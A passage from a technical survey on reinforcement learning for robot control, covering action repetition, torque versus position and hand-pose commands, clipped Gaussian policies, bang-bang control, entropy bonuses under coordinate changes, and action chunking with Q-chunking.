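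In their method, *safe action repetition*, the policy outputs an action and a radius at each decision. The agent repeats the action until the state is farther than that radius from where it was at the decision, then makes a new decision. The distance is the average change across the state's coordinates, after rescaling them to comparable units. The agent still has to sense the state at every step, but only the decisions enter the policy gradient. In the terms of the previous section, each run of repeated actions is an option with a constant action and a learned stopping rule.

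Park and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots, with steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds and eight runs per setting. Ordinary PPO failed at the shortest steps, even after they scaled its learning rate to match the step length. With safe repetition, PPO's performance hardly depended on the step length, and on some robots the shortest step gave the best result. PPO with safe repetition beat deep advantage updating on most of the robots, and at the shortest steps it needed on average 17.6 times fewer decisions. The two methods build on different learning algorithms, so the advantage over deep advantage updating did not come from repetition alone.

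In another test, random pushes disturbed a cart that was balancing a pole. As the pushes became more frequent, a policy that chose each action's duration in advance learned to choose shorter durations. The policy with safe repetition did not need to shrink its radius, because a push moved the state out of the region and ended the repetition. The method needs a distance measure that reflects real differences between states. Distances between joint angles and velocities do this, but distances between camera images do not, because two nearly identical images can call for opposite actions.

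The robot controller in *TARC* (2025) maximises reward subject to a cap on how often it may query the policy for a new action, so it has to reserve these queries for moments that require quick corrections.

Reducing the number of decisions doesn't help if each one becomes too coarse. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares several controllers in which each action shapes a short segment of a trajectory. When the interval between decisions increases from 32 milliseconds to 128, close to human reaction time, there are a quarter as many decisions to assign credit to. FAOC, the controller the paper introduces, kept most of its performance at the longer interval. The others lost considerably more, even though all of them used the same learning algorithm.

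## Robot commands: torque, velocity, position or hand pose

Motors move a robot's joints by applying *torque*, or turning force. A policy can choose the torques itself. It can also choose a target speed or angle for each joint, or a target *pose* (position and orientation) for the hand, and leave an ordinary control program, the *controller*, to compute the torques. The controller usually runs faster than the policy. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) used policies that made 20 decisions a second and controllers that updated the torques 500 times a second.

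Each type of command has a *control law*, a formula that turns it into torque τ. In the common versions below, a is the command, q and v are a joint's measured angle and speed, x and ẋ are the hand's measured pose and velocity, and K and D are fixed numbers called *gains*.

| Command | Control law |
|---|---|
| Torque | τ = a |
| Joint velocity | τ = D(a − v) |
| Joint position | τ = K(a − q) − Dv |
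| Hand pose | τ = JᵀΛ[K(a − x) − Dẋ] |

The velocity law is *proportional*, meaning that the torque is proportional to the error in speed. The position law is *proportional-derivative*, or PD. It acts like a spring of stiffness K that pulls the joint toward the target, together with a damper that resists motion. *Impedance control* in hand space applies the same spring and damper to the hand, so the hand gives way when it meets an obstacle. The term in brackets is the acceleration specified by the spring and damper, and multiplying it by Λ, the inertia felt at the hand, gives a force. The Jacobian matrix J converts joint speeds into hand speeds, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the hand into joint torques.

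A joint may not reach its commanded position. A leg that carries weight comes to rest below its target, where the controller's spring-like pull balances the load, so a policy can learn to set the target above the intended position. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore treats target angles as intermediate control variables.

The controller is part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's rule from the first section. Changing the type of command therefore changes the environment the policy learns in, even if the robot and the task stay the same.

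### The same noise, different motion

A policy explores by adding random noise to its commands. Suppose a frictionless joint with an inertia of 1 gets 20 commands a second, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a perfect controller carries them out. Under position commands, the joint shakes around a pose, and its angle has a standard deviation of 1 however long the episode lasts. Under velocity commands, the errors accumulate, so the angle's standard deviation is 0.5 after five seconds and doubles whenever the time quadruples. Under torque commands, the noise accumulates first in the speed and then in the angle, and eventually carries the joint far away. The angle's standard deviation is 1.4 after five seconds and grows eightfold whenever the time quadruples. The units of the noise differ, so only the growth rates are comparable.

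How soon an action takes effect also depends on the type of command. Suppose the policy raises one command by 1 and leaves all later commands unchanged. A position command moves the joint by 1 at once, and the next command moves it back. A velocity command moves it by 0.05, and the joint keeps that displacement. A torque command moves it by only 0.00125 before the next decision but leaves it with extra speed, so one second later the displacement is about 0.05, forty times as large. If the reward depends on the joint's angle, most of a torque command's effect on reward therefore comes after 20 more noisy actions. A good critic can shorten this delay by learning how the extra speed affects future reward.

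Real position controllers lie between these extremes, depending on their gains. With just enough damping to prevent overshoot, the joint covers 96 per cent of the distance to a new target within one decision if K is 10,000, 9 per cent if K is 100, and 0.12 per cent if K is 1. In the last case, the joint moves almost the same distance as it would under a pure torque of the same numerical size. A position controller with a low gain therefore behaves like a torque controller, as *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Any comparison between position and torque control is thus partly a comparison of gains.

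### Contact tasks in simulation

*A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, 2019) compares torque, PD and impedance control with *inverse dynamics* on a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm learns three tasks: inserting a peg into a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance, hammering a nail, and pushing a narrow block without toppling it. In inverse dynamics, a PD law sets each joint's acceleration and a model of the arm computes the torques to produce it, which compensates for the forces that moving joints exert on one another.

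They kept the states, rewards and discount factor the same, and trained policies with PPO and with *soft actor-critic* (SAC). SAC learns a critic from stored experience and adds a bonus for random behaviour. The table shows how many million steps each policy needed to reach about 80 per cent success.

| Algorithm and task | Impedance | Inverse dynamics | PD | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, hammering | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
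| PPO, insertion | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| PPO, pushing | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| SAC, hammering | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| SAC, insertion | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SAC, pushing | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.90 | not within 5 |

Policies learned fastest with impedance control in all six comparisons. PD control beat torque control in four, tied in one and lost in one. Varin and colleagues made learning easier for the torque policies by scaling the torques to the mass each joint moves, and by either switching gravity off or cancelling it. With gravity acting on the arm, the torque policies learned none of the tasks.

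The rewards depended mainly on the position or motion of the peg, nail or block. The arm acts on these objects with its hand, so a hand command affects them more directly than a joint command. A policy that commands joints must also learn which joint angles put the hand in the right place. In hammering, the impedance policy found the nail much sooner than the others. This is an advantage in exploration, but the experiment does not show whether credit assignment also improved.

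Martín-Martín and colleagues used PPO on a simulated Panda arm, with five runs per command. They added *variable impedance*, in which the policy chooses the gains as well as the movement, so the arm can be stiff in one direction and yielding in another. On a path through four points in free space, every command worked except torque and a hand controller with low fixed stiffness. On door opening, hand commands with medium, high or variable stiffness came close to complete success. Joint velocity reached at most 75 per cent success, and joint torques and positions failed.

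On the door task, a fixed medium stiffness did better than variable impedance early in training because it already suited the task. Variable impedance had a clear advantage only in wiping a table, where the policy had to press hard enough to clean but was penalized for forces above 40 newtons. It learned to press with 28 newtons on average and wiped the largest share of the stain. Without retraining, it also wiped a real whiteboard successfully in 8 of 10 trials.

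Policies with hand commands partly transferred to a different simulated arm, the Sawyer, while policies with joint commands did not, because the two arms' joints move the hand differently. But joint policies could also make larger movements per decision than hand policies, so the experiment's results on speed and energy use reflect this difference as well as the type of command.

### What changes inside the learning method

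Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tried to find out why the choice of command matters. They trained PPO with torque, velocity and position commands on standard simulated tasks, with ten runs per setting. They ran the policy and controller at the same rate, which removed one common difference between torque and the other commands. The choice of command had a large effect on Pendulum, Reacher (a two-joint arm) and a walking task, and a smaller effect on the others. No command was best on every task. For example, torque performed poorly on Reacher but well on walking.

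They first plotted PPO's loss around the trained policy by changing the network's parameters along two random directions. On Reacher, the loss surface for torque was rugged with many local optima, while the surfaces for velocity and position looked smoother. This could explain why torque did badly there. On the walking task, the surfaces for the two commands they compared looked alike, even though one command performed much better.

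They then measured the accuracy of the policy gradient, which relates more directly to credit assignment. At 20 points in training, they compared PPO's usual gradient, computed from 64 samples, with a reference computed from ten million. On Reacher, the commands that performed better had less accurate gradients. The same was true on walking for the first 700,000 steps, but after that the commands that performed better had more accurate gradients.

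Less accurate gradients are unlikely to be an advantage in themselves. The loss surface is flatter around a policy that has nearly solved its task, so small errors can greatly change the estimated gradient's direction. Schneider and colleagues compared policies at the same number of training steps, not at the same level of skill. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the loss surface, gradient accuracy and exploration.

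### From simulation to a real arm

Success in simulation poorly predicts which command works on hardware. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained 250 agents with PPO on reaching and pushing tasks. They compared 13 types of command, including torque and *increments*, which shift a target by a limited amount at each decision. All policies made 60 decisions a second. For each command and task, they trained five policies and tested the best three on a real Panda arm. The table shows percentage success rates for some of the commands.

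| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
| Joint position, increments from the measured angle | 100 | 86 | 99 | 48 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | too dangerous to run |

Joint velocity transferred best overall, though a variant that accumulated increments of joint velocity did better on pushing, at 96 per cent. Policies that commanded torque learned reaching faster than any others but did not learn pushing reliably within the same amount of training, and their pushing movements were too violent for the real robot.

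Aljalbout and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *tracking error*, the gap between a target and what the robot achieves by the next decision. A policy that commands absolute joint positions can command a jump across the whole range. Simulated and real joints follow such a distant target differently, so the policy ends up in states that it did not encounter in training. Commanding increments restricts the jump, but clipping a target that drifts past the robot's limits makes targets pile up there.

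The real arm in the study has a rate limiter, which restricts how quickly commands may change. When Aljalbout and colleagues added one to the simulation, learning became much worse. They suspect that the limiter broke the Markov property, because the effect of a command then depended on earlier commands that the policy could not see.

Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, extended the comparison to policies that take images from a camera on the arm's wrist. They used PPO to train policies with four types of command to pick up and push a small block, with ten runs each. In simulation, all four types picked up the block in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. On a real Panda arm, joint velocity and joint-position increments each succeeded in all 12 trials, hand-pose increments in 5 and hand velocity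 in none.

Joint-position increments took 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 for joint velocity, but their *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, was more than three times as high. In pushing, the median distance over ten trials was 40 centimetres for joint velocity, 10 for joint-position increments, 5 for hand-pose increments and zero for hand velocity. Joint velocity also had the most collisions, mainly because the gripper struck the edges of the block.

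Azimi and colleagues say that joint velocity commands produce smooth motion because the joint's angle is the sum of past velocities, so rapid fluctuations partly cancel. Fluctuations in a position target, however, enter the spring term directly, where the gain K multiplies them.

Hand commands can behave very differently depending on the controller, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the simulated studies in which hand commands did best. Azimi and colleagues converted each hand target into joint angles, a calculation that magnifies small errors in the model of the arm and can produce abrupt movements near certain poses. Martín-Martín and colleagues converted forces at the hand into torques, and their policy worked on a real arm.

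Azimi and colleagues also rescaled the commands for the real robot. They cut joint velocities to a fifth or less of their size in simulation, but kept joint-position increments the same or made them slightly larger. Their finding that joint velocity is best therefore applies to the combination of command, scale and gains they used. Policies trained with each of the four commands learned to pick up the block in simulation, so the differences on the real arm are evidence about transfer and provide little evidence about credit assignment.

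### Walking robots

Research on walking offers older evidence for position control and a stronger case for torque. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016) compared torques, simulated muscle activations, target joint angles and target joint speeds for animated figures. Target angles did best, which may be one reason most work on four-legged robots uses them, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that target angles often speed up early learning, but help far more when a policy imitates a recorded motion, which supplies a good default target for the policy to correct.

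In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained torque policies for a four-legged robot with 12 motors. With a simple reward for moving at the commanded velocity, the torque policy learned slowly at first but ended with a higher return than position control at any of three stiffness settings. On the real robot, the position policy fell after the second of two downward kicks, while the torque policy withstood three, although training had included no such kicks.

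Besides using different commands, the two policies made decisions at different rates. The torque policy made 200 decisions a second, while the position policy made 50 and relied on a PD controller that updated 200 times a second. The torque policy could therefore use information about the whole body at every update, while the PD controller reacted only to each joint's angle and speed. For the hardware tests, the researchers also had to give the position policy a somewhat different reward, because it did not learn well with the original one.

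The two policies also explored differently. With an output of zero, the position policy commands a standing pose, while the torque policy applies no force and the robot sinks to the ground. This is a plausible reason for the torque policy's slow start that doesn't involve credit assignment. To address the slow start, *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) first trains the policy to produce the torques that hold the robot up against gravity. With the resulting policies, a two-legged robot weighing about 100 kilograms walked stably at rates from 250 down to 62 decisions a second.

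That study also found that torque policies transferred to hardware better than position policies, because torque control lets a leg yield when the real robot or ground differs from the simulation. The arm experiments by Aljalbout and colleagues only partly support this ranking. In reaching, torque policies transferred better than absolute joint position policies but worse than joint velocity policies. In pushing, where the hand has to stay close to a hard table, the torque policies were too violent to run on the real arm.

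Controller gains and hyperparameters complicate all these comparisons. *Tune to Learn* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can adapt to any position-controller gains if hyperparameters such as the learning rate suit them. A command type that performs poorly under one set of hyperparameters may therefore do well under another. In the same study, stiff, heavily damped controllers still transferred poorly to real robots.

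None of these comparisons isolates credit assignment, because changing the command type also changes which motions the policy tries. Isolating it would require policies that produce the same motions and differ only in how the update credits them. Such a test is possible for a narrower problem, how to handle commands that exceed a motor's limits.

### Commands beyond the limit

Most policies for continuous commands are *Gaussian*, meaning that the network outputs a mean and the policy adds noise drawn from a bell curve. Because the noise is unbounded and motors have limits, the program clips any command outside the permitted range. This clipping is separate from PPO's clipping of importance ratios.

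Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and a Gaussian policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of its samples lie above the limit, and the motor executes all of them as 1. The policy gradient multiplies each action's advantage by the *score*, the gradient of the action's log-probability. The score with respect to this policy's mean is the sample minus 1.

If the program computes the score from the executed command, every command at the limit gets a score of 1 − 1 = 0. The half of the samples executed at full power then contribute nothing to the update, even if full power is the best choice, so the update is biased. If the program uses the original sample instead, the update is correct on average but noisy. For example, samples of 1.1 and 3 produce the same motion and return, but their scores are 0.1 and 2, so the second gets 20 times as much credit as the first.

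Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say the mismatch between Gaussian policies and bounded motors causes bias. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, treat clipping as part of the environment, so the action is the sample before clipping. They prove that the ordinary gradient estimate is then unbiased and that the problem is its variance.

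Their remedy gives all samples beyond a limit the same score. With limits α and β, it replaces the score of a sample u by

∇ log P(u ≤ α) if u is at or below α,
∇ log π(u | s) if u lies between the limits,
∇ log P(u ≥ β) if u is at or above β,

where P is the probability that the policy draws a sample on that side. In the example, every sample above 1 gets a score of 0.80, which is the average of the scores those samples had before. Their spread, a standard deviation of 0.60, disappears. Replacing a varying number by its average leaves the mean update unchanged. It also cannot add variance here, because all these samples have the same expected return.

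Fujita and Maeda's comparison of the two estimators is the most direct test of credit assignment in this section. For any given policy, the commands, motions and rewards are the same under both estimators, and only the credit differs. The comparison covered ten simulated tasks, with 50 runs per setting. Over a million steps, their estimator significantly improved the average return during training on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that uses larger batches.

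In PPO runs of ten million steps, the method raised that average from 3,107 to 3,650 on the simulated humanoid but slightly lowered it on a related task in which the humanoid has to stand up. On a simple problem with one decision per episode, the benefit disappeared when the batch grew from 5 samples to 100, as one would expect if the benefit comes from lower variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the method to a wider class of policies and proves a stronger guarantee on the variance.

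Chou and colleagues instead replace the Gaussian with a *Beta distribution*, which covers only a finite interval, so no sample can fall outside the motor's range. They report faster learning and higher scores than with Gaussian policies for two training algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) uses the same idea with PPO, and *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) adapts it to SAC. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) divides each motor's range into a finite set of values, which also prevents out-of-range samples, and reports large gains, especially on tasks with many motors.

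These methods change how the policy explores as well as how the update assigns credit. They also differ in how easily they let a policy use full power. A Gaussian policy with clipping can use full power most of the time by moving its mean past the limit, but Fujita and Maeda point out that a Beta policy has to become almost deterministic to stay near the limit.

### Policies that use only the extremes

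Full power is often the best choice. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) found that Gaussian policies on standard simulated tasks tend to end up switching between the largest and smallest permitted commands, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

The calculation of an action's value in the previous section explains why. Over a short time step, the action matters only through r(s, a) + ∇V(s)·F(s, a), the immediate reward plus the rate at which the state gains value. For many mechanical systems, the velocity of the state has the form F = f(s) + g(s)a, so it changes in proportion to the command. If the reward does not depend on the command, the only part that does is

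(∇V(s)·g(s)) · a

which is a straight line in a. Its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range, unless the slope is exactly zero. Seyde and colleagues derive the same result from optimal control theory. It applies to PD targets as well as to torques, since the PD law is also linear in the command.

Penalizing commands changes which command is best. With a penalty of c·a², the best command is the slope divided by 2c, as long as that lies within the limits, so moderate commands become optimal. With a penalty proportional to the size of a, the best command is either zero or full power in one of the two directions.

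To test how much intermediate commands matter, Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy with one that can choose only the two extreme commands for each motor. Across four training algorithms, including PPO and SAC, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as the originals. They did worse on tasks that penalise large commands, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In that task, the restricted policy swings the pole up but cannot choose the small forces that would hold it upright with a lower penalty.

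Better exploration might explain why policies limited to extreme commands performed as well as Gaussian policies. Large commands move the robot further, which helps it explore and could have made up for a worse final policy. Seyde and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of policy to copy a finished Gaussian policy, so that neither had to discover good behaviour through rewards. The copies limited to extreme commands did about as well as the Gaussian copies on every task except the humanoid, so the finished Gaussian policies had evidently come to rely mostly on extreme commands.

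On real robots, constantly switching between extreme commands wears out hardware, so designers penalize commands. In simulations where rewards were rare, these penalties sometimes stopped Gaussian policies from learning the task, because the policies learned to avoid the penalty by hardly moving and never found the reward. Policies limited to extreme commands could not reduce the penalty, so they kept moving and solved the tasks.

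The effect of an action penalty depends on the type of command. A penalty on a² discourages effort if a is a torque, speed if it is a velocity, and distance from the default pose if it is an angle measured from that pose. Chen and colleagues' reward for torque control penalises changes in the network's output from one decision to the next. The same term in a position policy's reward would discourage sudden changes in target angle rather than in torque.

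### An entropy bonus depends on the coordinates

SAC and other *maximum-entropy* methods add a bonus for randomness to the reward. As Varin and colleagues write it, the objective is the average of

Σₜ [ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

where H is the *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, and α sets the weight of the bonus. For continuous commands, H is the average of −log π(a | s), where π is a probability density. A density depends on the units of the command, and so does the entropy.

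Suppose b = h(a) expresses the same command in other coordinates, with exactly one b for every a. If h stretches a small interval by a factor |h′(a)|, the same probability covers a wider range and the density falls by that factor:

π(b | s) = π(a | s) / |h′(a)|

Taking −log of both sides and averaging gives

H(b) = H(a) + E[ log |h′(a)| ]

The robot's behaviour is identical in both coordinates, but the bonus differs by the last term.

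If the new coordinates only change the scale, this term is a constant. Measuring a joint's command in degrees instead of radians adds log 57.3, or 4.05, to the entropy. With α = 0.2, this adds 0.81 per joint to the policy's reward at every decision. This doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But if an episode ends when the robot falls, the constant becomes a reward for staying upright. Many programs scale all commands to the range from −1 to 1, but this only fixes one choice of units.

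If the stretching depends on the robot's state, the bonus favours some states over others. Take an arm with two links of length 1 that moves in a plane, and let θ be the angle by which the elbow is bent. The Jacobian converts joint velocities into hand velocities and stretches areas by |sin θ|, so

H(hand velocity) = H(joint velocity) + log |sin θ|

With the elbow at 90 degrees, the hand velocity and the joint velocity have equal entropy. At 10 degrees, when the arm is nearly straight, the entropy of the hand velocity is lower by 1.75. With α = 0.2, a policy that commands hand velocity then receives an entropy bonus 0.35 smaller per decision than a policy that commands joint velocity and produces the same motion. The bonus thus rewards the hand-velocity policy for keeping the elbow bent, whatever the task.

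For torque and PD control, the two entropies differ only by log K per joint, which is constant if the gains are fixed and the policy makes decisions at the same rate. Inverse dynamics and impedance control also involve the arm's inertia, which changes with its pose, so the difference varies from state to state. Varin and colleagues therefore did not optimise exactly the same objective for every command, including in their PPO runs, which had a small entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01.

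Many versions of SAC adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target, but the target has the same problem, because the same value allows different amounts of physical randomness under different types of command. Seyde and colleagues encountered this problem when they limited SAC to extreme commands, since the entropy of a choice between two options is on a different scale from that of a continuous density. On tasks with few motors, such as the cart and pole, some of their policies settled too early on one behaviour.

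PPO's importance ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because the factor |h′(a)| appears in both of its densities and cancels. The same cancellation occurs if the designer replaces the entropy reward with a reward for staying close to a fixed reference policy, measured by the average logarithm of such a ratio. This works only if the reference policy describes the same physical behaviour whichever command is used.

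## Robots that choose several movements at once

A robot arm needs dozens of commands to pick up a cube, and most only continue a movement already under way. With *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, outputs the next h commands, and executes them open-loop. Unlike frame-skip, which repeats a single command, a chunk can contain different commands.

The technique became popular in *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. A person moving a cube often has a route in mind that the current state does not reveal. A policy that outputs several commands at once can copy such a plan more faithfully than one that chooses a single command at each step.

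Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, brought chunks into temporal-difference learning with *Q-chunking*. The policy chooses a chunk, and the critic estimates the return from executing all of it, so credit goes to the chunk as a whole. In most of their experiments, a command is five numbers that set the hand's movement in three directions, the gripper's rotation and its opening. A chunk of five commands therefore has 25 numbers. A network can output them directly, without scoring every possible chunk. But the critic has to learn a function of 25 numbers instead of five, which is harder, as *SEAR* (2026) points out.

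### Three ways to update the critic

A *backup* is one update of the critic toward a target. The table compares three kinds. In it, R = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁ is the discounted reward over h steps.

| Backup | Estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Q(sₜ, aₜ) | rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) |
| n-step, single-action critic | Q(sₜ, aₜ) | R + γʰQ(sₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ) |
| Chunked | Q(sₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) | R + γʰQ(sₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ … aₜ₊₂ₕ₋₁) |

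The states, rewards and actions come from stored experience, except for the actions inside the Q of each target, which the current policy supplies.

The n-step backup is biased when another policy produced the data. Suppose that after some action a, the recorded robot continued well one time in ten and received a reward of 1, and otherwise wasted its next steps and received 0. The current policy would always continue well, so the value of a is 1 if there is no discounting. The n-step backup averages the recorded rewards and estimates this value as 0.1, because it attributes to a the results of later choices that the current policy would not make. Importance ratios can correct this bias, but they are often very noisy.

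The chunked backup uses the same rewards but credits them to all the actions that produced them. It learns a value of 1 for action a followed by the good continuation and a value of 0 for action a followed by the bad one, so the policy can pick the better chunk.

Both multi-step backups carry reward back faster than the one-step backup. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of step 100, the critic's estimates all start at zero, and each round of training updates every recorded step once, using the previous round's estimates. With one-step backups, only the action at step 100 has a value above zero after the first round. The action at step 99 gets one in the second round, and the action at step 1 gets one in round 100. With chunks of five, the chunk starting at step 96 gets a value above zero in the first round, the one starting at step 91 in the second, and the one starting at step 1 in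 the twentieth.

Fewer backups also give errors fewer chances to accumulate. If every backup adds an error of ε in the same direction and γ is 0.99, the estimate at step 1 is off by about 63ε after 100 backups but only 13ε after 20. The chunked critic has more inputs, so it may make larger errors per backup, which would partly offset this advantage. As with options, the discount γʰ still depends on the number of steps.

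### Learning to move cubes

Li, Zhou and Levine tested Q-chunking on 25 tasks from the benchmark OGBench. A simulated arm moves two, three or four cubes, solves a puzzle in which pressing a button also flips its neighbours, or operates a drawer and a window with locks. In the cube tasks, the reward at each step is −1 for every misplaced cube. In the others, it is −1 at each step until everything is in place. The methods in the table below trained for a million steps on recorded movements (the *offline* phase) and then for a million more while controlling the arm (the *online* phase). Each chunk had five commands.

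Q-chunking had two main versions. Both train a *flow* policy to imitate the recorded chunks. This is a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small changes, and it can represent several distinct ways of moving. The first version draws multiple chunks from this policy (32 in the cube tasks) and executes the one with the highest Q-value. The second trains another policy to maximise the Q-value, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, after the offline phase and after the online phase.

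| Version | Single actions, one-step backups | Single actions, n-step backups | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples | 51 → 63 | 25 → 50 | 52 → 86 |
| Policy with a penalty | 37 → 58 | 27 → 57 | 38 → 86 |

The gap was widest with four cubes, where single actions with one-step backups ended at 12 and 3 per cent success and action chunks ended at 73 and 77 per cent.

Chunking did not help every learning method. Li, Zhou and Levine also added it to RLPD, which trains a Gaussian policy online from the start and takes half of its training data from the recordings. RLPD's average success fell from 67 per cent with single actions to 61 per cent with chunks, and its success on the three-cube tasks fell from 41 per cent to 11. Adding a loss term that trained the policy to imitate recorded chunks raised the average only to 63 per cent and left the three-cube result at 11.

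Training a policy to stay close to the recorded data is not enough if the policy cannot represent that data. If the recordings show two ways around an obstacle, a Gaussian policy may average them into a path straight through it. Such a policy also usually adds independent noise to every number, so the commands within a chunk jitter relative to one another, much as they would if chosen separately. The versions that worked combined a flow policy with a limit on how far the robot could depart from the recorded chunks.

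### Faster credit or better exploration

Q-chunking could owe its success to faster backups or to more purposeful exploration. The offline results help to separate the two, because a program that learns from a fixed set of recordings does not explore. Offline, chunks raised average success by just one percentage point in each version, but individual tasks showed larger differences in both directions. In the version with a penalty, chunks raised success on the drawer-and-window tasks from 58 to 84 per cent but lowered it on the button puzzle from 100 to 63 per cent.

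Most of the gain came during online training. To see how the arm explored, the researchers recorded the position of its hand every five steps on one of the three-cube tasks. With single actions, the hand often paused or jittered, especially as it came down to pick up a cube. With chunks, it moved farther between recordings throughout training. It also reached a wider range of positions in the first 1,000 online steps, when neither method could do the task, so the difference probably wasn't just due to a more skilled policy. This supports the idea that chunks improve exploration. But better exploration also gives the critic better data, so its effect is hard to separate from improvements in the critic during online training.

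With four cubes, the penalty version reached 36 per cent with n-step backups and 3 per cent with one-step backups. The n-step results do not isolate the effect of faster backups, because n-step backups also add bias, but on those tasks the speed helped more than the bias hurt.

A third possible explanation comes from *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), which added chunks to *contrastive reinforcement learning*, a method that uses no backups. Its critic takes a state, an action and a possible goal, and is trained to predict whether the goal came later in the same recording or was picked at random from the data. Its score ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to the goal. Chunks of three actions improved success by 31.7 per cent on average on offline manipulation tasks and by 93.1 per cent on online walking and navigation tasks.

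Korniak and colleagues argue that the offline gain arises because three actions give the critic more information about where the robot is heading than one action does. Neither faster backups nor exploration can account for it. The benefit was largest where single actions were least informative. On button puzzles recorded with noisy movements, average success rose from 9 to 34 per cent, while on the same puzzles with cleaner recordings it barely changed, from 29 to 28 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that a short action is hard for a critic to evaluate because it barely changes the return.

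Lengthening the chunks helps only up to a point. On the three-cube tasks, Li, Zhou and Levine found that success rose as chunks grew to ten commands. With chunks of 25, the arm learned faster at first but ended with a lower success rate, although this was the only length that brought any real success on the hardest of the five tasks. With chunks of 50, it never succeeded. The researchers suspect that such long chunks either leave the arm unable to react or are too hard for the network to predict.

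### When the recorded actions were reactions

The proof by Li, Zhou and Levine that the chunked backup is unbiased assumes that a chunking policy collected the data, so that no action in a recorded chunk depended on the states reached during that chunk. People and most control programs violate this assumption because they respond to what happens as they act. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) analyzes the bias that arises when the data contain such responses.

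A simplified version of one of their examples shows the problem. An operator guides an arm that has to put a peg in a hole. The operator can give the peg a quick push, which lines it up with probability 0.1. If the peg lines up, the operator presses it in and earns a reward of 1. If not, the operator backs off and finishes by a slower route, which earns 0.6. Alternatively, the operator can aim carefully and insert the peg, which always earns 0.6. Pressing a peg that is not lined up earns nothing, and neither does backing off from one that is.

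In the recordings, the chunk "push, press" always earned 1, because the operator pressed only after a lucky push. The chunked critic therefore values it at 1 and ranks it above "aim, insert", at 0.6. But a robot that executes "push, press" without checking whether the push worked earns only 0.1 on average. More recordings of the same operator would not correct the error, because they would never include a press after an unlucky push.

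*Open-loop consistency* measures how well a set of recordings avoids this problem. The test replays the commands of a recorded chunk many times from the same starting state, ignoring new observations, and compares the resulting states with those in the recordings. The data are consistent to within ε if the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε between the two. The *weak* form requires this for each starting state, on average over the chunks recorded there. The *strong* form also requires it for every recorded chunk separately.

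If the operator tries the quick push in a tenth of all attempts, the peg data are weakly consistent to within 0.018, because "push, press" makes up only 1 per cent of the recorded chunks. They are strongly consistent only to within 0.9, because that chunk succeeded every time in the recordings but would succeed only one time in ten if replayed. A policy that maximises the critic's value selects such rare, overrated chunks, and a small average error does not prevent this.

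Li, Park and Levine prove bounds for both forms, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) and H̄ = 1/(1 − γʰ), which are the effective horizons in steps and in chunks. Under weak consistency, the critic's estimate for a policy that imitates the recorded chunks is off by at most

εHH̄

but the policy that maximises the critic's value can still lose almost half of the largest possible return. Strong consistency rules this out. If the data include the chunks an optimal policy would produce, and both the data and that policy's own recordings are strongly consistent, the learned chunking policy falls short of the best reactive policy by at most

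3εHH̄

however poor the rest of the data may be. With γ = 0.99, chunks of five and ε = 0.01, this allows a loss of up to 61 out of a possible 100. A more exact form of the bound gives 46, and the researchers construct problems that come arbitrarily close to it. Small inconsistencies can therefore be costly in the worst case.

The quality of the data matters much more for n-step backups. Suppose that, after every recorded action, the next steps in the data earn at least δ less than optimal behaviour would have earned. If the two methods look equally far ahead, chunks are the better choice when

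δ > 3εH

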